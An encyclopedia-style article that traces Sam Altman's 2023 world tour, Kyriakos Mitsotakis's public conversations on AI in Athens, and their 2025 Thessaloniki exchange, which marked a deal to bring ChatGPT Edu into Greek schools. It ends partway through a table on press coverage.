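# Kyriakos Mitsotakis and Sam Altman in public conversation on AI: Athens in 2023 and the documented exchange of 2025

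## Altman's 2023 tour and the missing Athens event

There is no known record that Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the prime minister of Greece, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed artificial intelligence in public in Athens in 2023. Their documented public conversation took place in Thessaloniki on 5 September 2025, with Altman joining by video link. To Vima reported that the event's theme was "AI in Schools". An Athens event in 2023 would have been plausible, since Altman spent much of that May and June travelling the world to meet users, developers and heads of government.

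Mitsotakis leads New Democracy, Greece's main centre-right party, and first became prime minister in July 2019. He was out of office for about a month in 2023, then returned, and was still prime minister in July 2026, when his office published his remarks to an American investor as *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ remarks during his conversation with Hemant Taneja* (2026). Altman, born in 1985, was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator until 2019 and has run OpenAI since then, apart from a few days in November 2023 after its board removed him. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring governments that had never heard of the company before wanted to meet Altman.

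### Where the tour went

Altman announced the trip on Twitter in March. *ChatGPT maker, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to visit India* (D'Cruze, 2023) listed 16 cities: Brussels, Dubai, Jakarta, Lagos, London, Madrid, Munich, New Delhi, Paris, Rio de Janeiro, Seoul, Singapore, Tel Aviv, Tokyo, Toronto and Washington. Two weeks later, *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (ETCentric, 2023) listed the same cities plus Melbourne. Neither list includes Athens, but OpenAI had also published a form on which anyone able to gather 500 people could offer to host a meeting, so more stops could still be added.

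Altman began in Toronto, where Brownell (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks about AI’s promise and peril*, described a downtown hall full of executives, developers and policymakers. The next day he testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, provides a rush transcript of the session. He then went to Rio de Janeiro and to Lagos, which Semafor called the only scheduled African stop. He was next due in Lisbon for the Bilderberg meeting, an annual private gathering of about 130 politicians and executives. *Bilderberg Group meeting in Lisbon* (2023), from the Greek news site Protothema, named him among the expected guests. *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI*, from Curto News, later reported that he had attended, but the article is partly machine-written and so less trustworthy than the other sources.

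Over the following week, Altman met leading politicians in France, Spain, Poland, Germany and Britain, Mukherjee and Coulter reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*. He also spoke in public in all five countries. IE University in Madrid counted more than 600 people in the audience. IDEAS NCBR (2023), a Polish AI research centre, hosted him at the University of Warsaw. Perrigo (2023) reported a handful of protesters outside his appearance at University College London in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. The Technical University of Munich, TUM (2023), filled its 1,100-seat hall within half an hour. In Paris he spoke at Station F, a campus for start-ups, and an audience member, adnanelhb (2023), posted a verbatim record, *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*.

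The later leg of Altman's tour took him to Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023). The Embassy of Israel, in *President Herzog meets OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and the Indian prime minister's office, PMIndia (2023), published their own notes of his meetings in Israel and India.

| Date in 2023 | Stop | On the spring lists? | Record |
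|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Toronto | Yes | Brownell |
| 16 May | Washington | Yes | Hendrix |
| Week of 15 May | Rio de Janeiro | Yes | Semafor |
| Week of 15 May | Lagos | Yes | Semafor |
| 18–21 May (dates of the meeting) | Lisbon | No | Protothema; Curto News |
| Week of 22 May | Madrid | Yes | IE University; Mukherjee and Coulter |
| 23 May | Warsaw | No | IDEAS NCBR |
| 24 May | London | Yes | Perrigo |
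| 25 May | Munich | Yes | TUM |
| 26 May | Paris | Yes | adnanelhb |
| Early June | Tel Aviv | Yes | Business Insider |
| Early June | Jordan | No | Business Insider |
| Early June | Doha | No | Business Insider |
| Early June | United Arab Emirates | Yes, as Dubai | Business Insider |
| 8 June | New Delhi | Yes | PMIndia |
| 9 June | Seoul | Yes | Business Insider |

Lisbon, Warsaw, Jordan and Doha were all added later. The Decoder (2023) reported that Altman also cancelled a planned visit to Brussels. So the absence of Athens from the spring lists is weaker evidence than it first looks.

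No complete list of Altman's actual stops has come to light. OpenAI's closing report of 29 June, *Insights from global conversations* (2023), gives totals (25 cities, 22 countries, six continents, four weeks) but no itinerary. The table covers 16 countries. Singapore is very probably the 17th, because the report mentions civil servants there whose work impressed the team on the trip. The total of six continents all but requires Australia, which is consistent with a stop in Melbourne. Adding Indonesia and Japan, both on the spring lists, brings the count to 20. That leaves two countries unidentified, or one if Altman did go to Belgium. Greece could be among them, but so could a great many other countries.

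### What Altman said about regulation

Much of what Altman said in public on the trip concerned how governments should regulate AI, beginning in Washington on 16 May. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman said he would create an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). He left open whether the agency should be American, and The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) described the proposal as "a U.S. or global agency". The law firm Pillsbury reported that Altman and another witness, Gary Marcus of New York University, both supported an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. On 22 May OpenAI wrote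 that such a body might inspect systems above a capability threshold, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

When Altman visited Europe in May 2023, the EU AI Act was well advanced but still a draft. The act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, with the heaviest for permitted uses classed as "high-risk". Members of the European Parliament had agreed their version earlier that month but still had to settle the final text with the member states and the European Commission. In response to ChatGPT, they had added a requirement that companies disclose the copyrighted material used to train such systems. The EU adopted the law in 2024.

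In London on 24 May, Altman complained to Perrigo about the law's high-risk category. The wording at the time might have placed ChatGPT and its underlying model, GPT-4, in that category, and OpenAI held that general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," Altman said, adding that there were technical limits to what was possible. But he called the law "not inherently flawed" and said he would like something between the traditional European and American approaches.

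People took Altman's remarks as a threat. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). By Friday 26 May, Altman was writing on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the draft, told Mukherjee and Coulter that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way" and that she hoped her colleagues would still stand firm.

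Altman spoke in Munich between the threat and its withdrawal. TUM, which hosted the talk, dates it to 25 May. DW puts it a day earlier, but the host's date is probably right. Altman said that "some sort of international framework" was a very good idea and that work on it should start as soon as possible. He opposed a pause in the development of powerful systems, which other entrepreneurs had called for that spring. He also refused an audience request to open-source the code, because a company cannot take back a model once it has released it. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) quotes him as saying a fortnight later that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea".

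At the end of May Altman also signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In Greece, Protothema's *OpenAI CEO signs letter warning AI could cause Human “Extinction”* (2023) reported the signing. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, signed as well, according to the newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week. The newsletter harshly criticized the statement, arguing that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms that regulators could already address, and made the danger seem like a natural event rather than the result of choices by the companies whose leaders had signed.

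Altman's request to the Senate for licences did not strictly contradict his threat to leave the EU over its rules. The licences and the international authority were for systems above some threshold of capability, and OpenAI gave superintelligence as an example of such a system. The European draft, by contrast, might have put new duties on products the company was already selling. A person can sincerely hold that the first sort of rule is needed and the second misdirected. That position would also have burdened OpenAI least in 2023, and critics could fairly point that out. According to Business Insider, *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had successfully lobbied the EU to water down the rules that would apply to ChatGPT.

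All this gave Altman a reason to meet European heads of government, whose ministers would help settle the final text. *What Did OpenAI Do This Week* described these meetings as an effort to win over people with influence over the rules, culminating in his meeting with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Greece is also a member state, so a meeting with Mitsotakis would have made sense.

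### Greece between two elections

The timing was bad for an event in Athens. Greece voted on 21 May 2023, while Altman was travelling, and no party won a majority. After the main parties failed to form a government, the president appointed Ioannis Sarmas, the judge who headed the Court of Audit, as caretaker prime minister on 25 May. His cabinet of independents took office the next day. Greeks voted again on 25 June, and Mitsotakis returned with a new government on 27 June, two days before OpenAI published its closing report.

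Mitsotakis was prime minister for only about the first ten days of the tour. He spent the first week at the end of an election campaign and the remaining days in the aftermath of an inconclusive result. Altman's movements in that period are also the best documented of the trip. He travelled from Toronto to Lagos via Washington and Rio, was due in Lisbon until the day of the Greek vote, and then had Madrid, Warsaw, London and Munich in the week that Mitsotakis left office. These schedules left little room for a public event in Athens.

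The days between the Paris talk and the Middle Eastern leg are less well covered, and Altman could have flown to Athens then. But Mitsotakis was in the middle of a second campaign and would have had good reason to publicise a meeting. When he met Barack Obama in Athens on 22 June, three days before the vote, Hellas Journal (2023) published the photograph, his Twitter post and his plans for the rest of the day. An on-stage conversation with the head of OpenAI, at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, would presumably have left at least as much evidence. Altman's public stops elsewhere drew attention. In London admirers mobbed him for selfies, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it had been like that nearly everywhere on the trip.

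The best source for the rest of 2023 is the prime minister's own website, which lists his meetings with technology companies in some detail. Two entries from that autumn and winter are examples. *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Yossi Matias* (Prime Minister of Greece, 2023) covers a public talk with a Google executive, and *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ meeting with Vice Chair and President of Microsoft* (Prime Minister of Greece, 2023) covers a meeting in Dubai. No entry on Altman from that year has surfaced, though a page-by-page reading of the archive might still find one. The gap means less for the weeks of the caretaker government, since a prime minister's website need not record what a party leader does.

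The earliest known contact between Mitsotakis and OpenAI came later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he met Chris Lehane, not Altman. The Greek state news agency, ANA-MPA, called Lehane the company's international relations manager in *PM Mitsotakis meets with AI company leaders in Paris*. When Mitsotakis did meet Altman in person, in New Delhi in February 2026, the Greek press covered it, as in Protothema's *Mitsotakis meets top AI leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

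The absence of public records makes a public conversation in Athens in 2023 very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a private one. OpenAI's closing report mentions talks with "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state" without naming any of them, and the Bilderberg meeting barred guests from disclosing who had said what. There is no evidence that Altman and Mitsotakis met privately that year, but a short meeting or phone call could have left no public record.

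## Conversations on AI that Mitsotakis held in Athens

Mitsotakis discussed AI on stage in Athens in 2023, with a Google executive in November and a venture capitalist in December, months after Altman's tour. In September 2025, a week after his conversation with Altman, he appeared in Athens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind. The transcripts of all three events cover enough of the same topics to show how his views changed.

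The settings were friendly. Google hosted the November event. Endeavor Greece, the local branch of a non-profit that supports entrepreneurs, organised the other two. Mitsotakis's wife, Mareva Grabowski, had persuaded Endeavor to come to Greece. The conversations are therefore better evidence of what he wanted to say about AI than of how well his positions stand up to hostile questions.

### Google's anniversary, November 2023

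Google celebrated 15 years in Greece on 30 November 2023, in a former tobacco factory in Athens. Mitsotakis spoke there with Yossi Matias, a Google vice president for engineering and research, and Peggy Antonakou, who ran the company's Greek business. The Greek Prime Minister's website carries only Mitsotakis's answers and does not name a moderator.

Mitsotakis said that AI would affect every area of policy, and singled out climate and civil protection, health care and education. He hoped for earlier warning of floods and wildfires and earlier diagnosis of skin cancer, and also mentioned tax evasion and traffic lights. In Greek City Times' *15 years of Google in Greece* (2023), Matias described a flood service that covered 80 countries and forecast floods up to seven days ahead, and a fire detector that used satellite images updated every 15 minutes.

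Language models worried Mitsotakis more, especially in schools. He asked how a teacher would know whether a pupil had written their own essay. He had once driven across the United States with paper maps, and he wondered what would happen to human cognitive abilities if software took over such tasks. He also asked whether job applicants had a right to an explanation when an algorithm screened their CVs. He did not mention children's mental health.

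Mitsotakis admitted that he had no clear answer on regulation. He praised the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and expected the EU AI Act to keep Europe in the lead. He thought a global regime would have to include the big technology companies, unlike climate conferences, where only states make commitments. He feared that democracies would restrict themselves while other countries used AI as a geopolitical tool. He also warned that politicians who did not understand language models might overregulate out of defensiveness. Altman had proposed an international body to inspect the most powerful systems. Mitsotakis discussed who should take part in a global regime but did not specify what it would do.

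Mitsotakis described fakes of politicians like himself as a risk to democracy. He said that the more footage there is of a politician, the more convincing a fake will be, and that 2024 would be a big year for elections. He asked how technology companies could help protect them. iefimerida's *PM Mitsotakis at Google event* summarised Matias's remarks but included no answer to that question.

Mitsotakis said nothing about AI destroying jobs. Antonakou gave the only employment figure, saying a planned data centre would support more than 19,400 jobs.

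Mitsotakis wanted Greece to become a "global thought centre" for the ethics of AI, and asked who would do this if the home of classical philosophy did not. That argument is weak by itself, since people in any country can study Aristotle. His other point, that Greeks are overrepresented among AI scientists, is more useful to a government, although many of those scientists work abroad.

### An evening with investors, December 2023

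On Monday 18 December, Mitsotakis joined Neil Rimer, co-founder of the venture capital firm Index Ventures, at Endeavor Greece's end-of-year party at the Athenee in Athens. Panagiotis Karampinis, Endeavor Greece's managing director, moderated. *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with co-founder of Index Ventures, Neil Rimer* (2023), published by the Greek Prime Minister's Office, gives the event's title as "Greece and the world of 2024". Endeavor Greece's fuller transcript, *Prime Minister's discussion with Neil Rimer* (2024), is mostly about the economy, stock options and start-ups, and covers AI in depth only near the end.

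Mitsotakis again began with AI in government. He said he was surprised that the answers from a new chatbot on gov.gr, the state's online portal, stayed articulate and polite when people tried to provoke it. He offered the state as a test customer for young companies, which could use public data to work on problems such as Athens traffic and gain visibility in return. He raised regulation only by asking his advisers what the national strategy should be and how it should fit with the EU AI Act.

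Mitsotakis said more about ethics. He expected AI to produce new philosophers of global reach, and said that Greece could contribute "ancestral intelligence", a phrase he later credited to his sister Alexandra. Rimer joked that he had been waiting for someone to explain how Greece invented AI. Rimer's own case for Greece was commercial: three people with a prototype can overtake a large company because it is committed to the products it already sells. That is as encouraging for founders in any other small country as it is for Greek founders.

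Democracy and job losses are absent from the transcript. Mitsotakis mentioned "opportunities and risks" once and referred to ethical dilemmas, but did not describe any particular danger. His audience were mostly founders and investors, which may explain why his remarks differed from those he made at Google's event less than three weeks earlier.

### The High-Level Advisory Committee on AI

The advisers he mentioned at both events were the High-Level Advisory Committee on AI. Greek Reporter (2023) covered its announcement on 19 October 2023, and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Greece tackles Artificial Intelligence with team of experts*, reported its first meeting the following Wednesday. Mitsotakis did not sign the decision legally founding the committee until 16 January 2024. The government gazette published it the next day as *Σύσταση, συγκρότηση και λειτουργία Συμβουλευτικής Επιτροπής για την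 Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Greek Prime Minister's Office).

The decision names 11 unpaid members under Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They include John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, and Andreas Stavropoulos, a venture capitalist who was also vice-chair of Endeavor Greece. Their tasks were to follow the technology, find fields where Greece had an advantage, suggest how ethical rules and innovation could coexist, and help promote Greek positions in the European debate. The committee could only advise and had no public money.

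In November 2024 Mitsotakis explained to Stavropoulos why he had set it up, in a conversation the Greek Prime Minister's Office published as *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ discussion with Andreas Stavropoulos*. He believed that AI could transform the country after its long financial crisis, especially "the business of government". So many Greeks abroad were experts in the field that it seemed logical to him to ask them. He had wanted a document that was "not just theoretical", with specific proposals for building up Greek AI companies, improving government and making Greece a leader in smart regulation.

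This is close to the brief he had described in 2023, but he now emphasized regulation as an opportunity more. He wanted Greece to look for flexibility within the EU AI Act, for example through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. He also suggested handling anonymous data without the strict limits of a data protection mentality that might belong to the previous century. A year earlier, at Google's event, he had described the GDPR as a step in the right direction.

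The committee's report appeared the same month. Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation*, called Greece "a relative latecomer" and the strategy a matter of existential importance. Among their principles was that AI should not replace human endeavour solely to reduce costs. They also wanted the form of oversight, including human oversight, to depend on the system and its use. Naftemporiki's *High-Level Advisory Committee on AI proposes 6 flagship projects* listed their main proposals:

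- a model system for collecting and governing data
- a centre of excellence for research and teaching
- an AI platform for education
- support for AI companies, computing resources and investment
- a shared store of Greek texts and cultural works, so that language models handle Greek better
- a global forum on AI ethics, together with an observatory on AI and democracy.

The last of these would give some institutional form to the ambition Mitsotakis had voiced since 2023. Soon after receiving the plan, he said at a workshop also attended by Hassabis that the government's next step was to carry it out, according to the Greek Prime Minister's Office (2024).

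### Hassabis at the Odeon, September 2025

When Hassabis and Mitsotakis met again in Paris in February 2025, they discussed a possible visit to Athens, ANA-MPA reported. The visit took place on Friday 12 September. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AI that predicts the structure of proteins, met Mitsotakis and several ministers in the morning. In the evening they spoke at the Odeon of Herodes Atticus, a Roman theatre below the Acropolis. The moderator was Linda Rottenberg, Endeavor's co-founder and chief executive and a classmate of Mitsotakis at Harvard, who put the audience at 5,000. The organisers had moved the event to avoid a clash with Greece's basketball semi-final against Turkey, according to Newsday (2025).

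In the Greek Prime Minister's Office's transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis rejected the technology industry's motto "move fast and break things". He wanted developers to study systems scientifically before releasing them widely. He suggested that regulators could concentrate for now on products and services, whose effects on the public are more tangible than those of research. Ideally, in his view, countries would agree on minimum standards for deployment. This approach would leave laboratories largely in charge of research on how to keep autonomous systems under control, a problem he also mentioned.

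Mitsotakis was more concerned with incentives. He argued that if companies and countries are racing to build the most powerful model, none of them has a reason to regulate. He said the world would eventually need a global arrangement, especially an understanding between the United States and China. He called the EU AI Act "reasonably well thought out" but did not want Europe to regulate alone. In the meantime, he would prioritize certain issues, naming the mental health of children and teenagers and the effect of AI on democratic debate.

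Mitsotakis said companies should design products with the user's age in mind, and he was open to governments banning social media below a certain age if that failed. He conceded that this was more a question about social media than about AI, but said smarter algorithms would become better at holding a child's attention. Greece already had Kids Wallet, a platform that helps parents set up their children's phones.

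Rottenberg then told Hassabis about a classmate's child, in their twenties, who had used a competitor's chatbot as a therapist and friend before taking their own life. Later Mitsotakis asked how a system should be programmed to respond when a 16-year-old raises suicide. Hassabis agreed that these matters needed great care and said Google was thinking about them. But he described no specific safeguard, and in answering Mitsotakis he moved on to consciousness and AI as a tool for human flourishing.

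Both men hoped that AI could improve democratic debate. Mitsotakis blamed social media for much of the polarisation and imagined AI as "a gentle tool to challenge our beliefs". Hassabis pictured a personal assistant that would sift information in its user's interest, and hoped that the market would favour such products. Mitsotakis had just said that social media companies made their money from engagement and had no interest in real dialogue, which is a reason to doubt that hope. Hassabis replied, in effect, that people can tell an assistant in plain language what they want. This is a real difference from social media, but a company might still earn more from an assistant that people find hard to stop using.

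Mitsotakis and Hassabis differed most over jobs and wealth. Mitsotakis said that AI would destroy many jobs, including white-collar ones, and strain pension systems. He expected serious social unrest if people saw "obscene wealth being created within very few companies". Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, was at least five to ten years away. He expected it to have perhaps ten times the impact of the industrial revolution, at ten times the speed. He thought it could bring "radical abundance", but that sharing the gains was more a question for governments and social scientists than for technologists. Mitsotakis wanted the companies to admit that disruption might come sooner than expected.

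Pressed on what Greece was doing about jobs, Mitsotakis pointed to retraining and closer links between education and the labour market. He also argued that service economies like Greece's were safer in the short term than manufacturing economies, because robots would not be serving tourists soon. This is plausible for hotels and restaurants, but much less so for accountants or translators, who also work in services and whose kind of work he had just described as under threat. Hassabis advised students to learn how to learn and to keep studying mathematics and science.

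Mitsotakis saw AI mainly as a chance for Greece to catch up and even "leapfrog" other European countries, both through start-ups and through better health care, education and civil protection. One of the EU's first seven AI factories, built around a supercomputer under construction at Lavrio, would give Greek companies computing power. That morning, in remarks quoted in Protothema's *Demis Hassabis to Mitsotakis* (2025), Hassabis had praised Greek start-ups and said that Greece could help shape AI governance alongside the rest of Europe. On stage, Hassabis emphasised this diplomatic role, suggesting that Greece might lead the EU towards a more nuanced debate. But he also said that Europe would have influence only if it was at the leading edge of the technology, which is a much harder condition for Greece to meet than hosting the discussion.

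### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Mitsotakis repeated at the Odeon much of what he had said in 2023. He still saw government as one of AI's most promising users and favoured the same areas for its use. He still worried about deepfakes, defended the EU AI Act and wanted the companies involved in making the rules. He also repeated his argument that evolution had shaped the brain over millions of years and that people might lose abilities they no longer exercised.

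Children's mental health was the clearest addition. In November 2023 he had talked about pupils using AI to write their essays. By November 2024 he was calling social media algorithms addictive, naming children and democracy as his two main concerns, and planning to teach parents about the controls on their phones. Ten months later he was considering a ban. At the Odeon, he brought up children himself when Rottenberg asked about regulation in general.

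His view of employment changed later and more sharply. No one seems to have asked him about job losses in 2023, so his silence then means little. In June 2024, at a conference on Aristotle and AI in Athens, he spoke of "tremendous implications" for the workforce and warned that profit gave companies a reason to hurry, according to the Greek Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the conference “The Lyceum Project”*. Yet when Stavropoulos asked him that November whether AI would take people's jobs, he said he did not expect a great "jobs extinction", at least in the short to medium term. In September 2025 he said that displacement was already under way in the United States and that society was not ready.

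When Mitsotakis spoke of the threat to elections in 2023, he pointed to the coming year's votes around the world. Protothema's *Mitsotakis* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he told Daskalakis that he feared "massive turmoil" at the next Greek election, and that Greece would follow Denmark in protecting people's images from fakes. He repeated the warning about the election at the Odeon, when the vote was two years away.

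Mitsotakis's proposals for children were more developed than those for workers. He already had a platform in use for children and was willing to consider a ban. For workers, he proposed retraining, which he called difficult to carry out, and appealed to the companies to talk.

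## The Thessaloniki conversation of September 2025

Mitsotakis spoke with Altman at an event in Thessaloniki's exhibition centre on Friday 5 September 2025, a week before he joined Hassabis at the Odeon. The prime minister was due to speak at the city's annual trade fair the next day. The event, "AI in Schools: Artificial Intelligence in Education", marked a deal to bring ChatGPT into Greek state schools. Altman took part online, according to Newsbomb's *PM Mitsotakis*. The education minister, Sofia Zacharaki, moderated, according to the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charity that funds the school programme.

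No full transcript or recording of the 5 September conversation has been found in English or Greek, although the Greek Prime Minister's Office published the whole of the Hassabis conversation. The nearest known equivalent is a briefing note on the school programme, which two MPs from the opposition party PASOK summarised in a parliamentary question the following April. The evidence for what the two men said is therefore limited to press reports and statements by the partners, who had a deal to promote. These sources cover Mitsotakis much better than Altman.

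### What Mitsotakis said

Mitsotakis described four strands of Greek AI policy, according to iefimerida's *PM Mitsotakis*. The first was government, where officials would look for repetitive processes to automate, starting with his own office, and civil servants would become more productive. The second was applications in sectors such as health and education, and the third was AI start-ups that choose to operate in Greece. The fourth was the worldwide debate on AI ethics, where he took a personal interest in Greece's position. He had raised all four subjects in Athens in 2023.

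To Vima has the fullest quotations. Mitsotakis called the opportunities in health "truly immense". He said that Greece, after a difficult period, could now support many AI start-ups at home and abroad, and that European funds would help it become an AI hub. He also wanted the many Greek specialists working in other countries to come home, though none of the reports includes an explanation from him of what would persuade them.

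On education, he talked mostly about teachers. He said AI could help them organise lessons and support children who learn at different speeds, and could take over some of their paperwork. Pupils were already using ChatGPT, he said, so the question was how to integrate such tools to improve learning. There is no sign that he asked Altman his 2023 question about pupils' essays, although it becomes more pressing when schools themselves provide the chatbot.

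Pagenews' *Digital Teachers, Smarter States* (2025), an openly celebratory article, adds that Mitsotakis was excited by the idea of a personal digital tutor for every pupil, whatever their region or family income, which would reduce the need for expensive private lessons. He proposed AI advisers for pupils preparing for the Panhellenics, the national exams. If such a tutor worked as well as a paid one, poorer families would gain the most. But the announced terms of the deal include no exam adviser, and a pilot in 20 schools could do little to reduce private tuition across the country.

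Mitsotakis also said that children's mental health would be "a key part of the regulations we establish for AI". He said he believed in entrepreneurship but also supported EU-level rules "to protect both democracy and minors". According to Pagenews, he cited Kids Wallet as a way to verify age. No report mentions him naming a rule that he wanted for ChatGPT in particular.

That gap is notable because OpenAI was being sued at the time. In *OpenAI comes to Greek secondary education and start-ups*, Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April were suing the company and Altman himself, alleging that ChatGPT had created a psychological dependency that led to the death. OpenAI had announced new parental controls that same week. Mitsotakis had named children's mental health as a priority, yet no account of the on-screen conversation has either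 man mentioning the lawsuit or the new controls.

### What Altman said

Very little of what Altman said is on record. The Onassis Foundation reported him as saying that use of ChatGPT in Greece had risen sevenfold over the previous year, that nearly 60% of the users were under 35, and that AI could be a catalyst for positive change in societies that embrace it. Pagenews also quotes him as wanting technology to help people "learn, create, and thrive", and as saying that its potential was greater than that of any earlier tool.

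Both numbers came from OpenAI. In its announcement of the deal, the company specified that the sevenfold rise was in weekly active users (OpenAI, 2025). It gave no starting figure, so it is impossible to work out how many people the rise represents. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said only that "millions of Greeks" used ChatGPT regularly.

Pagenews quotes Altman as saying that "AI adoption" had grown sevenfold "in recent years, especially among people under 35". This is probably a loose rendering, since OpenAI's growth figure covered one product over a single year. The age figure describes current ChatGPT users and does not show that young people accounted for most of the growth. Altman's words may well have been translated from English into Greek and back, so the quotation is poor evidence of his exact phrasing.

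In these reports, neither man discusses job losses, catastrophic risk or the oversight of advanced models. Mitsotakis came closest to the subject of jobs when he described automating repetitive government work as a gain in productivity. Altman had asked the US Senate in 2023 to license the most powerful AI systems, but there is no sign that he raised the idea again in Thessaloniki. The reports are too short to rule out that these subjects came up. Mitsotakis talked at length about jobs with Hassabis a week later, but the transcript of that conversation doesn't show what he had said to Altman.

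### What the partners agreed

The partners in OpenAI for Greece are OpenAI, the Greek government, the Onassis Foundation and Endeavor Greece. The partnership rests on two memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent that are usually not legally binding. The partners signed the memorandum on schools that Friday, and OpenAI scheduled the signing of the one on start-ups for the next day. The text of the school memorandum was apparently still unpublished in April 2026, when the PASOK MPs, and then four other MPs, asked the education ministry to provide it. The terms are known only from the partners' announcements.

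The school programme uses ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to educational institutions. It runs on the company's latest models, has no advertising and gives the education ministry administrative control. According to the PASOK MPs' summary of the prime minister's note, each school manages its own accounts, with separate roles for teachers and pupils and access settings by age or class. Teachers can build custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot set up for a particular task, to plan lessons, write tests or handle administration. Pupils are to use the chatbot for personalised learning, developing ideas, foreign languages and research projects.

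The Onassis Foundation called the product "fully compliant" with the GDPR, while OpenAI wrote that the product "supports GDPR compliance". OpenAI's wording is more careful because compliance also depends on how the ministry and schools handle pupils' data.

OpenAI described a pilot in the 2025–26 school year whose first phase would teach teachers about AI and help them use it responsibly in their own work. The Onassis Foundation leads the implementation with local partners, including The Tipping Point in Education, which oversees the training. OpenAI helps design the training and provides technical support. A joint task force oversees the pilot, with members from the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the Onassis Foundation.

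The foundation pays for the programme, runs it from day to day and helps to supervise it. OpenAI mentioned no independent evaluator. It expected the programme to spread through the Greek school system after "successful outcomes", but did not define success. The organisations that launched the pilot, all of which had praised it in advance, would therefore largely decide whether it had worked.

OpenAI promised a selection of schools that would reflect "regional and socio-economic diversity". According to the Onassis Foundation, the 20 schools include six of its own Onassis Public High Schools, which were about to open, and some Model and Experimental schools, which are state schools with a special status. Newsbomb instead listed the Model and Onassis schools in addition to the 20. The foundation describes its schools as having a strong social character, so the group may still be diverse. But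 results from new schools with a wealthy sponsor would also be weak evidence of what happens in ordinary ones.

Sources also disagree about the pupils' ages. Carassava wrote in *Greece Partners with OpenAI to Bring AI Tools to Public Schools* that the pilot would take place in 20 "middle schools". The headline of *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026), by the Cypriot newspaper Politis, likewise refers to 20 *gymnasia*, the Greek lower-secondary schools, which would put children as young as 12 in the programme. Both are almost certainly mistaken, because OpenAI and the Onassis Foundation, which are in a better position to know, each specified upper-secondary schools, for pupils of about 15 to 18.

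The Greek AI Accelerator, the part of the deal for start-ups, offers selected companies OpenAI's technology and credits to pay for it, mentoring from OpenAI engineers, and workshops on growth, compliance and safety. Founders also visit OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and meet investors. Companies working on education, public services, health care or climate have priority. Endeavor Greece runs the programme with OpenAI, and the partners promised a public report on its impact. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to roll out ChatGPT Edu in Greek schools and support startups* (2025) described it as OpenAI's first accelerator in Europe with government backing.

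OpenAI presented the accelerator as a way to create opportunities in Greece for talented people who would otherwise leave. Takis Theodorikakos, the development minister, hoped it would also attract Greeks back from abroad, New Greek TV reported. The accelerator only partly fulfils the wish Mitsotakis had expressed to Altman. Credits and mentoring make it cheaper to start a company in Greece, but introductions to investors in California could also help a founder move there. OpenAI stands to gain either way, because a start-up that builds its product on free credits has a reason to become a paying customer later.

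OpenAI already had a partnership with Estonia to bring ChatGPT to secondary schools before it made its deal with Greece. It listed that partnership in its announcement of the Greek deal, along with others in Norway and Britain. The announcement said Greece would be "among the first countries" to use ChatGPT Edu, but Global Government Forum's *Greek government strikes deal with Open AI to use tools for education* (2025) said Greece was expected to be the first in the world.

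### Who signed for Greece

OpenAI wrote that Mitsotakis and several ministers signed the school memorandum, along with Lehane, his colleague Kevin Mills and Anthony Papadimitriou, the president of the Onassis Foundation. The foundation lists the same three men as signatories, but names Zacharaki as the only signatory for the government and lists Mitsotakis among those present. Newsbomb and Carassava also name Zacharaki.

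Two other sources name Mitsotakis as a signatory, but they add little to OpenAI's statement. *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses* (Sekularac, 2025), a Reuters report written in Belgrade, relied on that statement, and Greek News Agenda used almost the same words. The evidence that he signed therefore comes from a single company announcement. Zacharaki probably signed for the government while Mitsotakis looked on, although both may have signed.

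### How the press covered it

Greek City Times reported before the fair that Altman would announce the school programme there. Afterwards, outlets disagreed about whether the conversation was news.

| Report | Led with | Conversation mentioned? | Risks raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekularac (Reuters) | The memorandum | No | None |
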